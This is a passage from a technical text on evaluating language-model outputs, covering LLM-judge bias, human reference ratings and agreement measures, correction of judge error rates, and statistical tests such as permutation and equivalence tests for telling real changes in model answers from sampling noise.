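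A balanced design can cancel out a judge model's bias. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with GPT or Claude models after reading a description that oversold, undersold or matched the model. GPT-5 scored the quality of what they produced. Each of the three groups had 27 GPT users and 27 Claude users. If GPT-5 had added half a point to all work done with GPT models, every group's average would have risen by a quarter of a point, and the differences between the groups would have stayed the same. A comparison of GPT users with Claude users would have been off by half a point.

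In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) show how much results can depend on the choice of judge. They reworded benchmark problems without changing the correct answers and counted how often eight models' answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One language model wrote the rewordings, a second checked that the correct answer hadn't changed, and a third judged the responses. In the main set-up, the models solved the original problem but failed at least one rewording in 45.9% of cases on average. With other models in the three roles, this figure fell to between 34.0% and 36.2%. The rate of change from wrong to right moved by at most 2.9 percentage points. The models' ranking by fragility hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 or more.

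Thakur and colleagues conclude that no single role dominates, but the writer was the only role they replaced by itself. Replacing it changed the right-to-wrong figure by 1.7 points. Replacing the checker and the judge together changed it by 9.7 points, and the experiment can't show how much of that change came from each.

A constant error also doesn't cancel in their measure. Each problem had about 20 rewordings, and a problem counted if the model failed even one. If a judge treats originals and rewordings exactly alike but wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers at random, a model that answers every version correctly will still seem to fail at least one of 20 rewordings on $1-0.99^{20}\approx18\%$ of problems.

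Thakur and colleagues also warn that a judge may be more lenient with borderline answers to reworded prompts than with borderline answers to the originals, or the reverse. Using a different language model as the judge can't rule this out if all the models share the bias, and the study had no human ratings to compare with the judges' ratings.

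## Collecting human ratings and checking automatic scores against them

To learn how often an LLM judge or an encoder is wrong, an evaluator has to compare its scores with human ratings. A *human reference set* is a sample of output pairs that people have rated for this purpose. The evaluator can use it to reject a measure, choose between measures, or correct a measure's errors.

### Choosing the pairs, the criterion and the raters

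Random sampling wastes much of the raters' time. If one pair in 20 truly differs, 200 random pairs contain about ten that differ, too few to tell a judge that catches 90% of them from one that catches 70%. Dividing all the pairs into bands by automatic score and drawing the same number from each band usually works better. The evaluator should also record how many pairs each band held, because estimating an overall rate requires weighting the bands by those counts.

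An even spread of pairs makes the measure look more accurate, since it includes more of the very close and very distant pairs, which are easy to rank. Kong and colleagues reported correlations of −0.861 and −0.717 from a sample like this, and the correlations would probably be weaker for random pairs.

Bands based on one measure can also make that measure's errors hard to find. If an encoder scores reversed advice as nearly identical to the original, the reversals will all be in its closest band, among many harmless pairs. It helps to draw extra pairs from that band and to add pairs on which two measures disagree. Including some known paraphrases and reversals will show whether the raters are paying attention.

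Raters need a written criterion as much as a judge does. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) developed their rating instructions with two mathematics experts and four English experts, and revised them after trying them on three to six sample tasks. In the final version, they instructed English teachers to pick the feedback that differed most in what the student should change, and to ignore tone, length and style.

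The raters also need enough expertise to notice the differences that matter, such as a wrong dose. Hiring experts can be affordable. Nam and colleagues paid 17 teachers $50 an hour for three to five hours each, or $2.30 to $3.90 per judgement.

### Labels, scales and odd ones out

Same/different labels give the judge's error rates directly, but they don't record how large a difference is.

Raters can score how similar two outputs are in meaning on the 0 to 5 scale from the standard sentence-similarity task. A 5 means that two sentences have the same meaning, and a 0 means that they have nothing in common. One rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4, so raters need a description of each point and some practice before they start.

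Choosing the odd one out of three texts avoids the problem of people using a scale differently. The first version of *IDEAlign*, by Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025), converts these choices into a score for each pair:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\text{number of times the rater picked neither } A \text{ nor } B}{\text{number of triplets that contained both}}$$

This score depends on the third text, so two equivalent answers can get quite different scores. Answers A and B to the tablets question both say to continue. Suppose a rater looks only at the recommended action. If the third text is C ("Stop"), the rater will always pick C, and the pair scores 1. If it is D (which adds a mention of side effects), all three answers recommend the same thing, so the rater has to guess and the pair scores 1/3 on average. Allowing raters to answer "no clear odd one" would reduce this problem. Nam and colleagues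 instead asked their experts to rate how difficult each choice was.

### Agreement between raters

The percentage of labels on which raters agree can mislead, because two people who almost always answer "same" will agree most of the time by chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between raters on the same item. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled at random among the items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a numerical scale, the difference between two ratings is usually squared, so a 0 against a 5 counts 25 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

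Suppose two raters label 100 pairs. They both say "same" on 86, both say "different" on 4, and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but $D_e$ is 0.165, so alpha is only $1-0.10/0.165=0.39$. If they had both said "same" on 45 pairs, both said "different" on 45, and still disagreed on 10, alpha would be 0.80. Alpha therefore also depends on how the evaluator sampled the pairs. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

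Disagreement among raters limits how well any automatic measure can score. If one human label in ten is wrong at random, a perfect judge will appear to be 90% accurate, and a judge that is actually 90% accurate will appear to be 82% accurate. For ratings on a scale, if a share $r$ of the variance in one rater's scores reflects real differences and the rest is random error, a perfect measure has an expected correlation of $\sqrt r$ with those scores. With $r=0.5$, that correlation is 0.71, and it rises to 0.91 if the scores of five raters are averaged. A fair target is therefore for the measure to agree with the human raters as well as one careful rater agrees with the others.

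Raters can disagree without anyone being wrong, because an answer such as D can reasonably be read in two ways. Keeping the individual labels as well as the majority verdict preserves this disagreement.

### IDEAlign: 36 measures against expert choices

Nam and colleagues collected expert judgements on two education tasks. For the reasoning task, eleven mathematics teachers and two language models wrote notes on what students understood in four classroom transcripts. Ten other mathematics educators then made 640 odd-one-out choices among the notes. For the feedback task, 32 English teachers and four language models commented on 18 student essays, and seven English teachers made 458 choices of the same kind. The texts averaged about 140 words.

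The researchers compared the choices with 36 automatic measures: BLEU, 16 encoders with and without post-processing, two topic models (which describe a text by the mix of subjects in it), and LLM judges. They scored each measure by the *Hellinger distance* between its predicted probabilities $q_i$ and the experts' shares of choices $p_i$ for the three texts:

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}}$$

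This is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common. The table also gives Spearman correlations, taken from the 2025 version, between each measure's ranking of pairs and the experts' ranking.

| Measure | Reasoning, Hellinger | Reasoning, correlation | Feedback, Hellinger | Feedback, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.650 | – | 0.493 | – |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.360 | 0.449 | 0.373 |
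| 16 encoders, unprocessed | 0.650 to 0.653 | −0.07 to 0.13 | 0.481 to 0.490 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| LDA (topic model) | 0.639 | 0.278 | 0.476 | 0.155 |
| BERTopic (topic model) | 0.619 | 0.491 | 0.495 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring pairs | 0.624 | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4.1, odd one out | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.618 |
| Experts' own choices, resampled | – | 0.812 | – | 0.906 |

By Hellinger distance, the encoders look no better than guessing on the reasoning task and barely better on the feedback task, while GPT-4.1 does clearly better on both. The topic models had an advantage because the researchers tried several settings and kept the one that best matched the experts.

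### Was the comparison fair to embeddings?

An encoder can't pick an odd one out directly, so Nam and colleagues converted its cosine similarities into probabilities. For three texts A, B and C, their formula reduces to

$$P(A\text{ is the odd one})=\frac{\mathrm{sim}(B,C)}{\mathrm{sim}(A,B)+\mathrm{sim}(A,C)+\mathrm{sim}(B,C)}$$

Encoder scores fall in a narrow range, so the formula gives nearly equal probabilities. Suppose the cosines are 0.85 for B and C, 0.80 for A and C, and 0.75 for A and B. The encoder puts A furthest from the others, but the formula gives A a probability of only 0.354, against 0.333 for B and 0.313 for C.

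The score for guessing on the reasoning task is exactly the distance between equal probabilities and a single choice, $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1/3}}=0.650$, and its reported standard error is zero. Every reasoning triplet must therefore have been judged by one expert, or by several who all agreed. Against such a choice, an encoder with the cosines above would score 0.636 if it agreed with the expert every time, and 0.664 if it always gave the expert's choice the lowest probability. A score of 0.650 is therefore almost no evidence of whether an encoder is good or bad. This limit didn't apply to GPT-4.1 when it picked the odd one out, because the researchers asked it five times and used the shares of its answers as probabilities.

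When GPT-4.1 scored pairs and its scores went through the same formula, its lead over guessing on the reasoning task fell from 0.109 to 0.026. Some of that drop could be because scoring pairs is harder for the judge.

The accuracy figures can't settle the question because the appendix gives them only for the LLM judges, but they do show that these judges are less accurate on close calls. GPT-4.1 matched the experts on 70.6% of the reasoning triplets that the experts found easy and 44.1% of those they found hard. Random guessing would match 33%. The appendix reports 73.4% and 35.0% instead, but its standard errors imply only about 80 easy and 20 hard triplets. Those counts fit the feedback data but are far too small for the reasoning data, so the first pair is probably right.

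The rank correlations are more useful because the encoders' scores don't pass through the formula. They confirm that the encoders failed on the reasoning task, where the best one reached 0.133 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.558 by scoring pairs. On the feedback task, the Hellinger distances exaggerate the gap. The best encoder, OpenAI's cpt-text-large, reached a correlation of 0.563, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.555. Asking GPT-4.1 for the odd one out raised its correlation to 0.618, but that comparison slightly favours GPT-4.1 because its pair scores came from the same kind of triplet choices as the experts' did. BLEU is another sign that the Hellinger distance misses information. By that measure, BLEU scored the same as guessing on the reasoning task, but its ranking agreed with the experts' better than any encoder's did.

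The judge's lead on feedback also depended on its settings. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased GPT-4.1's distance from 0.374 to 0.444, and adding background on the essay topic increased it to 0.455. By comparison, the distance for one encoder, SimCSE, was 0.415 after post-processing.

Nam and colleagues suspected that the encoders were responding to style, so they rewrote the two notes with the lowest average similarity scores more formally. The similarity between the notes rose by 17 to 82% for five encoders and by 5% for GPT-4.1, and fell by 2% for Claude Sonnet 4. This fits the idea that encoders are more sensitive to style, but the test used only one pair of texts. The rewriting also changed more than style, since both new versions begin with "Students are debating" and one drops a remark that the number the students count is the exponent. Percentages exaggerate the contrast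 too, because a rise of 0.1 is 50% of a starting score of 0.2 but only 12.5% of 0.8.

The researchers recommend using LLM judges to sort texts before a person reads them. GPT-4.1 found 87% of the reasoning notes and 62% of the feedback that experts most often picked as odd. In the 2025 version, Nam and colleagues resampled their data and found that the rankings became stable at about 600 expert choices for reasoning and 300 for feedback.

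### Correcting a rate with labelled pairs

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how often outputs differ. Suppose people's labels show that the judge catches 90% of real differences ($s=0.9$) and wrongly flags 20% of equivalent pairs ($f=0.2$). It flags 34% of all the pairs ($q=0.34$). Solving the earlier equation for the measured share gives the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.34-0.20}{0.90-0.20}=0.20$$

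Without the correction, the evaluator would report 34% instead of 20%. The corrected figure is sensitive to $f$. If the true false alarm rate were 15%, the corrected figure would be 25%, and if it were 25%, the corrected figure would be 14%. To estimate a false alarm rate of 20% to within five points either way, an evaluator needs about 250 equivalent pairs with human labels.

The calculation has to account for the sampling bands. Suppose the evaluator labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged pairs. With the rates above, about 53 of the flagged pairs and 3 of the unflagged pairs will be real differences. Computing $s$ and $f$ directly from these pairs gives 95% and 33%, which leads to a "corrected" rate of 2%. Weighting each group by its share of all the pairs gives the right rate, $0.34\times0.53+0.66\times0.03=0.20$.

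*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects an average without estimating $s$ and $f$ separately. It takes the judge's average over all $N$ pairs and adds the average gap between people and the judge on $n$ randomly chosen pairs:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(H_k-J_k)$$

$J$ is 1 if the judge flags a pair as different, and $H$ is 1 if people say that it differs. If the judge flags 34% of 10,000 pairs, and on 200 labelled pairs it flags 68 while people flag 40, then it overestimates the rate by $(68-40)/200=0.14$. The corrected estimate of the share of pairs that people would say differ is $0.34-0.14=0.20$. The method also works for average scores on a scale.

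This method removes the judge's bias, but it reduces the number of human labels needed only if the judge is accurate. With the error rates above, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, slightly worse than the 2.8 points from using the 200 human labels alone. A judge that caught 95% of differences and wrongly flagged 5% of equivalent pairs would lower the standard error to 1.6 points. A later version of the method gives a noisy judge less weight. With the original error rates, it would give the judge about half weight, and the standard error would be 2.3 points.

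For a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator should label pairs or answers from both sides, in case the judge's error rates differ between them.

### Correcting individual scores

Sometimes the evaluator needs a better score for each item, not only a better average. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a method for this called Bridge. It assumes that people's ratings reflect a hidden score $Z^h$, and that the judge's score $Z^l$ is a shifted version of it:

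$$Z^l=\beta Z^h+\gamma^\top X$$

$X$ is a list of features such as the length of the answer, and $\gamma$ measures how far each feature pushes the judge away from people. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either from its token probabilities or by running it many times.
2. Convert those probabilities into one continuous score for each item.
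3. Fit a regression for ordered ratings that predicts the human rating from that score and, if there is enough data, from the features.

The researchers tested six judges on two public datasets of human ratings, one with scores for single answers and one with preferences between two answers. They used between 20 and 320 human labels for the correction and left out the features. On both datasets, the corrected ratings matched the human ratings more often than the raw ones. Their probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that ratings predicted with 70% probability occurred closer to 70% of the time. Bridge always did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities. Putting rated examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly.

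With the features included, all six judges scored longer answers lower than people did on both datasets. *PRIMEAPE* found a small bias in the other direction, so correcting for length without checking against human ratings is risky. The judges also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging answers.

These were ratings of quality. An evaluator could fit the same regression to 0 to 5 ratings of similarity in meaning, with the difference in length between the two answers as a feature, but Maia Polo and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that the estimates can mislead if the regression leaves out an important feature, and that the effects they found are associations, which don't prove what causes the judges' errors.

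### Rating answers against an expert reference

Another design compares each answer with a reference text instead of with another answer. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) use "drift" to mean distance from an expert's answer, not change over time. Specialists wrote a reference answer to each of 62 questions, and at least two others reviewed it. Then 47 volunteers rated ten models' answers against these references from 1 ("completely unfaithful") to 5 ("completely faithful"), giving 29,140 ratings. The researchers converted each rating $R$ into a deviation of $(5-R)/4$.

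Before starting, each rater practised on five questions and had to agree with expert ratings at least 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items rather than from raters or noise, was 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average deviation of 47.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4%, while the other eight models were between 77.6% and 80.5%.

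The ratings had weaknesses that these agreement figures don't show. Each participant collected the answers by pasting the questions into the models' own websites, so a rater could have remembered which model wrote which answer, even though the researchers removed the model names before the rating stage. The raters also apparently scored the answers they had collected themselves, so the figures measure agreement between ratings of different answers from the same model, not ratings of the same answer.

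Aledhari and colleagues found that automatic similarity scores explained less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. Their conclusion that only people can detect this kind of drift is too strong, because they tested embeddings, word overlap and features such as length, but no LLM judge. The two models that people rated closest to the references also had the highest average embedding similarity, though Gemini led the third model by only 0.002. The human and automatic scales aren't comparable, although the researchers emphasize that the gap between Claude and ChatGPT was 33.5 points in the human ratings and 1.2 points in the automatic scores.

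Scoring against a single reference also penalises good answers that take another approach, as the researchers acknowledge. Distance from a reference is also a poor measure of the distance between two answers. If the reference says to keep taking the tablets, an answer that says to stop and a refusal could both score 1, so the score would not change if a model switched from refusing to giving dangerous advice.

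### Where human ratings are weak

Tu and colleagues found errors in human labels even for texts as short as image captions. Longer texts make the task harder, because a rater can easily miss one altered sentence in two pages of advice. The experts in *IDEAlign* rated 11% of the reasoning triplets and 16% of the feedback triplets as difficult, though the texts were rarely longer than a page.

Raters may also lack the expertise to judge technical content. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, every rater scored every subject, but only 19 of the 47 worked in software or data science, six in healthcare and five in law. Someone who can't follow a piece of code may end up checking whether it looks like the reference. The work took about 60 hours per person, and one participant gave the rating furthest from the reference in 68% of the 620 combinations of model and question. Removing that person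 barely changed the results, because 46 others had rated the same combinations. In a reference set with only two or three raters, one such person could skew the results.

Raters can judge long answers more accurately if they consider one extracted item at a time, such as the recommended dose, with the surrounding passage in view. The evaluator can measure how much they still miss by planting reversals of meaning in some answers. If people overlook 30% of the reversals in long answers and an automatic judge finds them all, many of the judge's correct verdicts will look like false alarms when compared with the human labels. Before lowering the judge's score, the evaluator should show a specialist the disputed pairs, with the relevant sentences marked.

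## Telling a real change from sampling noise

Two samples from an unchanged model usually differ somewhat, so an evaluator needs to measure how much such samples differ before attributing a difference to a new prompt or to fine-tuning.

Comparing one old answer with one new answer isn't enough to identify a real change, even a large one. If the share of answers that tell the patient to stop the tablets doubles from 5% to 10%, an old answer and a new one will disagree about stopping 14% of the time, but two old answers already disagree 9.5% of the time.

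### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between answers, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

| Model | Temperature | Same prompt repeated | Prompt reworded |
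|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | 0.966 | 0.789 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.518 | 0.440 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | 0.471 | 0.403 |

At temperature 0.7, gpt-4o-mini's answers had a Jaccard distance (1 minus Jaccard similarity) of 0.56 when the prompt was reworded and 0.48 when the original prompt was repeated. Without the repeats, an evaluator might attribute the whole 0.56 to the rewording. Jaccard similarity counts paraphrases as differences, so these figures don't show how often the substance changed.

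Answers vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that one model gave 80 different answers when asked "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

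The answers differed because the server was also handling other users' requests. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round each sum, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the most probable token. When the researchers made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. Evaluators who use a shared server should therefore alternate runs of the old and new versions, in case the load differs from day to day.

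The Feynman runs also show a problem with another of Nicholson's measures, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. Nicholson treats this ratio as roughly the chance that a second run gives a different answer from the first. The ratio is 0.08 for the Feynman prompt, but at least 92% of pairs of runs differed, because the most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000 runs.

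Setting the temperature to 0 can also hide or exaggerate changes in the response distribution. Suppose the first word of an answer, "Keep" or "Stop", decides the advice. If the probability of "Stop" rises from 10% to 40%, the model will still say "Keep" every time. If it rises from 49% to 51%, every answer changes from "Keep" to "Stop". *GYROval* (2026) cites Miller, who wrote a guide to error bars for model evaluations and warns that lowering the temperature may bias the estimate or move the variance elsewhere instead of removing it.

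### Shuffling the answers

Rauba and colleagues offer a general test for a change in the response distribution, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It has four steps:

1. Draw $k$ answers from the original set-up and $k$ from the altered one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of answers within the original set ($P_0$), and of every pair with one answer from each set ($P_1$). With $k=20$, that makes 190 scores in the first collection and 400 in the second.
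3. Measure how much the two collections of scores differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Pool the $2k$ answers, deal them at random into two new sets of $k$, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this $B$ times and count how often the divergence is at least as large as the original one.

If $M$ is the average of the two distributions of scores, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_0,P_1)=\tfrac12\sum_x P_0(x)\log_2\frac{P_0(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x P_1(x)\log_2\frac{P_1(x)}{M(x)}$$

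It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Cosine similarities rarely repeat exactly, so the evaluator has to sort the scores into bins first, or nearly every comparison would come out close to 1. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{count}}{1+B}$$

The p-value is the estimated probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change being tested had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

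The test shuffles answers because, if nothing has changed, the labels "original" and "altered" are arbitrary. With $k=20$, shuffling the similarity scores instead would wrongly treat the 590 scores from 40 answers as independent observations. Each original answer contributes to 39 of those scores, so one odd answer shifts all 39 together. Shuffling the answers also needs no new calls to the model.

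A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift under the chosen similarity function. If the encoder places "keep taking your tablets" and "stop taking your tablets" close together, the advice could reverse without a significant result. With most encoders, a change in style can also affect the scores, so a significant result does not imply a shift in meaning, although Rauba and colleagues write that it does.

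The test has a blind spot as well. Suppose the similarity function registers only the advice, and the share of answers that say "stop" goes from $p$ to $q$. Two original answers disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and an original and an altered answer with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. The difference between these is

$$(q-p)(1-2p)$$

which is zero whenever $p=\tfrac12$. A model that used to split evenly between "stop" and "continue" and now always says "stop" would look unchanged. Running the test a second time with the two sets swapped would reveal the change. Energy distance avoids the problem because it also uses the variation within the altered set, and here it equals $2(q-p)^2$.

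### A count by hand

With few enough answers, an evaluator can go through every possible shuffle. In the earlier line example, four answers sit at 0, 0, 1 and 1 before a change and all four sit at 0.5 afterwards, which gives an energy distance of 0.5. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight points count as "before":

| Split | Number of ways | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 against four at 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
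| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 against 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0.5 against 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, or the mirror image | 32 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5 against the same | 24 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 70 splits reach the observed value, so $p=14/70=0.2$. Every answer moved, and the result still isn't significant.

The problem is the sample size. If the same pattern appeared with eight answers on each side, 142 of the 12,870 splits would reach 0.5, and $p$ would be 0.011. With three on each side there are only 20 splits, and swapping the two sets never changes the energy distance, so even a large change can't bring $p$ below 0.1. A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size. An evaluator needs about 435 answers on each side to have 80% power to detect a rise in "stop" answers from 5% to 10%.

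Power also depends on the statistic. On the same eight points, Rauba and colleagues would compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distances within the original set, which are all 0 or 1, and the distances between the two sets, which are all 0.5. Only two of the 70 splits match the observed divergence, so $p=0.03$. The evaluator has to choose the statistic before seeing the data, because trying both and reporting the smaller p-value would produce too many false alarms.

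### Harmless rewordings also change the answers

With larger samples, a test can detect real differences that are too small to matter. Acharyya and Priebe asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, allowing only "yes" or "no". It answered "yes" 87.0% of the time when the question had "RA Fisher" and 94.8% when it had "R.A. Fisher". They give the second question in two forms, one of which also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not be the only cause. With about 210 answers to each version, an ordinary test would usually detect this difference, though no user would care about it.

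Their solution is a *composite null*. Instead of asking whether the new prompt gives the same distribution as the original, the test asks whether it gives the same distribution as any of a set of harmless rewordings. The evaluator samples $m$ rewordings, estimates the share of "yes" answers $\hat p_j$ for each, and compares them with the share $\hat p'$ for the new prompt:

$$T=\min_{j}\,|\hat p_j-\hat p'|$$

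The change counts as real only if $T$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose five rewordings of the tablets question get "stop" in 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 9% of answers, and a version that mentions the patient's nationality gets it in 10%. If the original wording got 5%, the rate has doubled, but the new rate is only one percentage point above the highest rewording.

In the Fisher example, this test rarely flagged the dots as a change. It still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough samples, a change to "geneticist". The result depends on what the evaluator counts as harmless. Acharyya and Priebe's harmless set included "biostatistician", which some people would consider a different job. A looser set makes real changes harder to detect.

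The experiment also took over 20 million calls, though on a small model these cost only about $200. The method and its proofs cover only yes-or-no answers. For open-ended answers, Acharyya and Priebe tried an ordinary energy-distance test on embeddings, but it too often reported a difference between "RA" and "R.A.". They leave the composite version for open-ended answers to future work.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler baseline, a paraphrase. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of bias.

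Yang and colleagues' paraphrases have to match the size of the edit under study. On one triage question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and those that altered 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. The effect was larger than the variation between repeated runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not clearly exceed the effect of a matched paraphrase. An evaluator who wants to attribute an effect to one particular feature of an edit therefore needs to compare it with a matched paraphrase as well as with repeated runs of the same prompt.

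The reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed modest effects. To check that their test could detect a strong effect, the researchers also asked, "Is this patient male?" Swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, far more than paraphrasing did.

Two edits can also change about the same share of answers even though only one shifts them in a consistent direction. A gender swap might move 15% of answers towards less treatment, while a paraphrase moves 7% towards less and 7% towards more. In a test on short biographies, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the gender changed the model's choice between "professor" and "nurse" only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by about 40%.

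Their most sensitive measures need the model's probabilities for a fixed list of options, which open-ended answers don't have. An evaluator could use energy distance instead. For each prompt, the evaluator would compute the distance between the answers to the original prompt and the answers to the edited one, subtract the distance between the original answers and the answers to a matched paraphrase, and test whether the average difference across prompts is above zero.

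### Showing that nothing important changed

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how LLM judges respond to reworded instructions, points out that two different prompts induce different distributions, so the effect cannot be exactly zero, whatever the data show. It therefore also compares its results with the smallest effect worth caring about. In *NOLLI* (2026), four models did significantly better on puzzles in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 percentage points, and the researchers had decided to tolerate gaps of up to 10.

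The opposite error is to treat a non-significant result as proof that nothing changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None included a predefined limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

An *equivalence test* uses that margin. The usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

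Suppose five answers in 100 say "stop" both before and after fine-tuning, and the evaluator would accept a change of up to three points either way. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval runs from about −5.1 to +5.1 points, so the test can't establish equivalence. With 50 in 1,000 both times, the interval shrinks to about ±1.6 points and the model passes. A distance between two sets of answers can't fall meaningfully below zero, so the evaluator only needs to show that the interval's upper limit is below the accepted margin.

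The equivalence margin should be based on the consequences of a change. Aledhari and colleagues tested whether eight models were equivalent to within five points, and repeated the test at three and seven points to see whether the choice of margin mattered. They justified the five-point margin by comparing it with gaps of 30 to 48 points between better and worse models. But those gaps came from the same study and are weak evidence of how much a five-point difference would affect a user.

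### Comparing prompt by prompt

Some questions get "stop" far more often than others. If the evaluator uses the same prompts before and after a change and takes the difference for each prompt, this variation cancels out. In a permutation test, the evaluator does this by shuffling answers only within each prompt.

Singh's figures show how much this can save. If $p_d$ is the share of test questions that one model gets right and the other wrong, and $m$ is the margin, the formula for the number of questions is

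$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

With the typical $p_d$ of 0.12 and a margin of two points, the evaluator needs 1,855 questions, or 7,722 if they ignore the pairing.

Singh says these numbers give 80% power when the true difference is zero, but the formula gives 60% because both one-sided tests have to succeed and each fails 20% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended power and raises the requirement to about 2,570 questions. The reduction from pairing is still about fourfold.

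Comparing answers prompt by prompt also reveals changes that cancel out in the total score. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model and found that their scores on 1,000 mathematics questions differed by only 0.58 points, although 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. When answers are sampled at a higher temperature, some of these changes would occur between two runs of the same model, so they need a null comparison too.

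Testing each prompt separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real change, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. By their formula, keeping the same power with 20 tests requires about 1.9 times as many answers per prompt. Each test also needs at least 399 shuffles, because with fewer the p-value can't get as low as the new threshold of 0.0025.

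Holm's correction, which *JudgeSense* uses, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the evaluator only needs to know whether anything changed, a single test on the average distance over all the prompts needs no correction.

### Paraphrases are not separate prompts

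An evaluator might write 50 questions, paraphrase each one ten times, and count 500 prompts. But if a model handles one version of a question badly, it will probably handle the others badly too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrects for this kind of overlap with the *design effect*,

$$1+(c-1)\rho$$

where $c$ is the number of items in each group and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups. With ten paraphrases and $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is 3.7, so the 500 prompts carry as much information as 135 independent ones. Writing 100 paraphrases of each question would raise that only to 163. Writing 500 questions with ten paraphrases each would raise it to about 1,350.

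To get a confidence interval that allows for this, the evaluator can use a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw 50 questions at random from the 50, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every paraphrase and every answer, before and after, that belongs to each question drawn.
3. Recompute the average change.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results, or the middle 90% for an equivalence test.

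*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the texts within each group as well and gives more cautious results.

Correcting for related data sometimes changes the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27% but didn't change the ranking of the models. In *JudgeSense*, treating related models as independent overstated the precision by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. After the correction, two of the four tasks no longer showed an effect large enough to matter.

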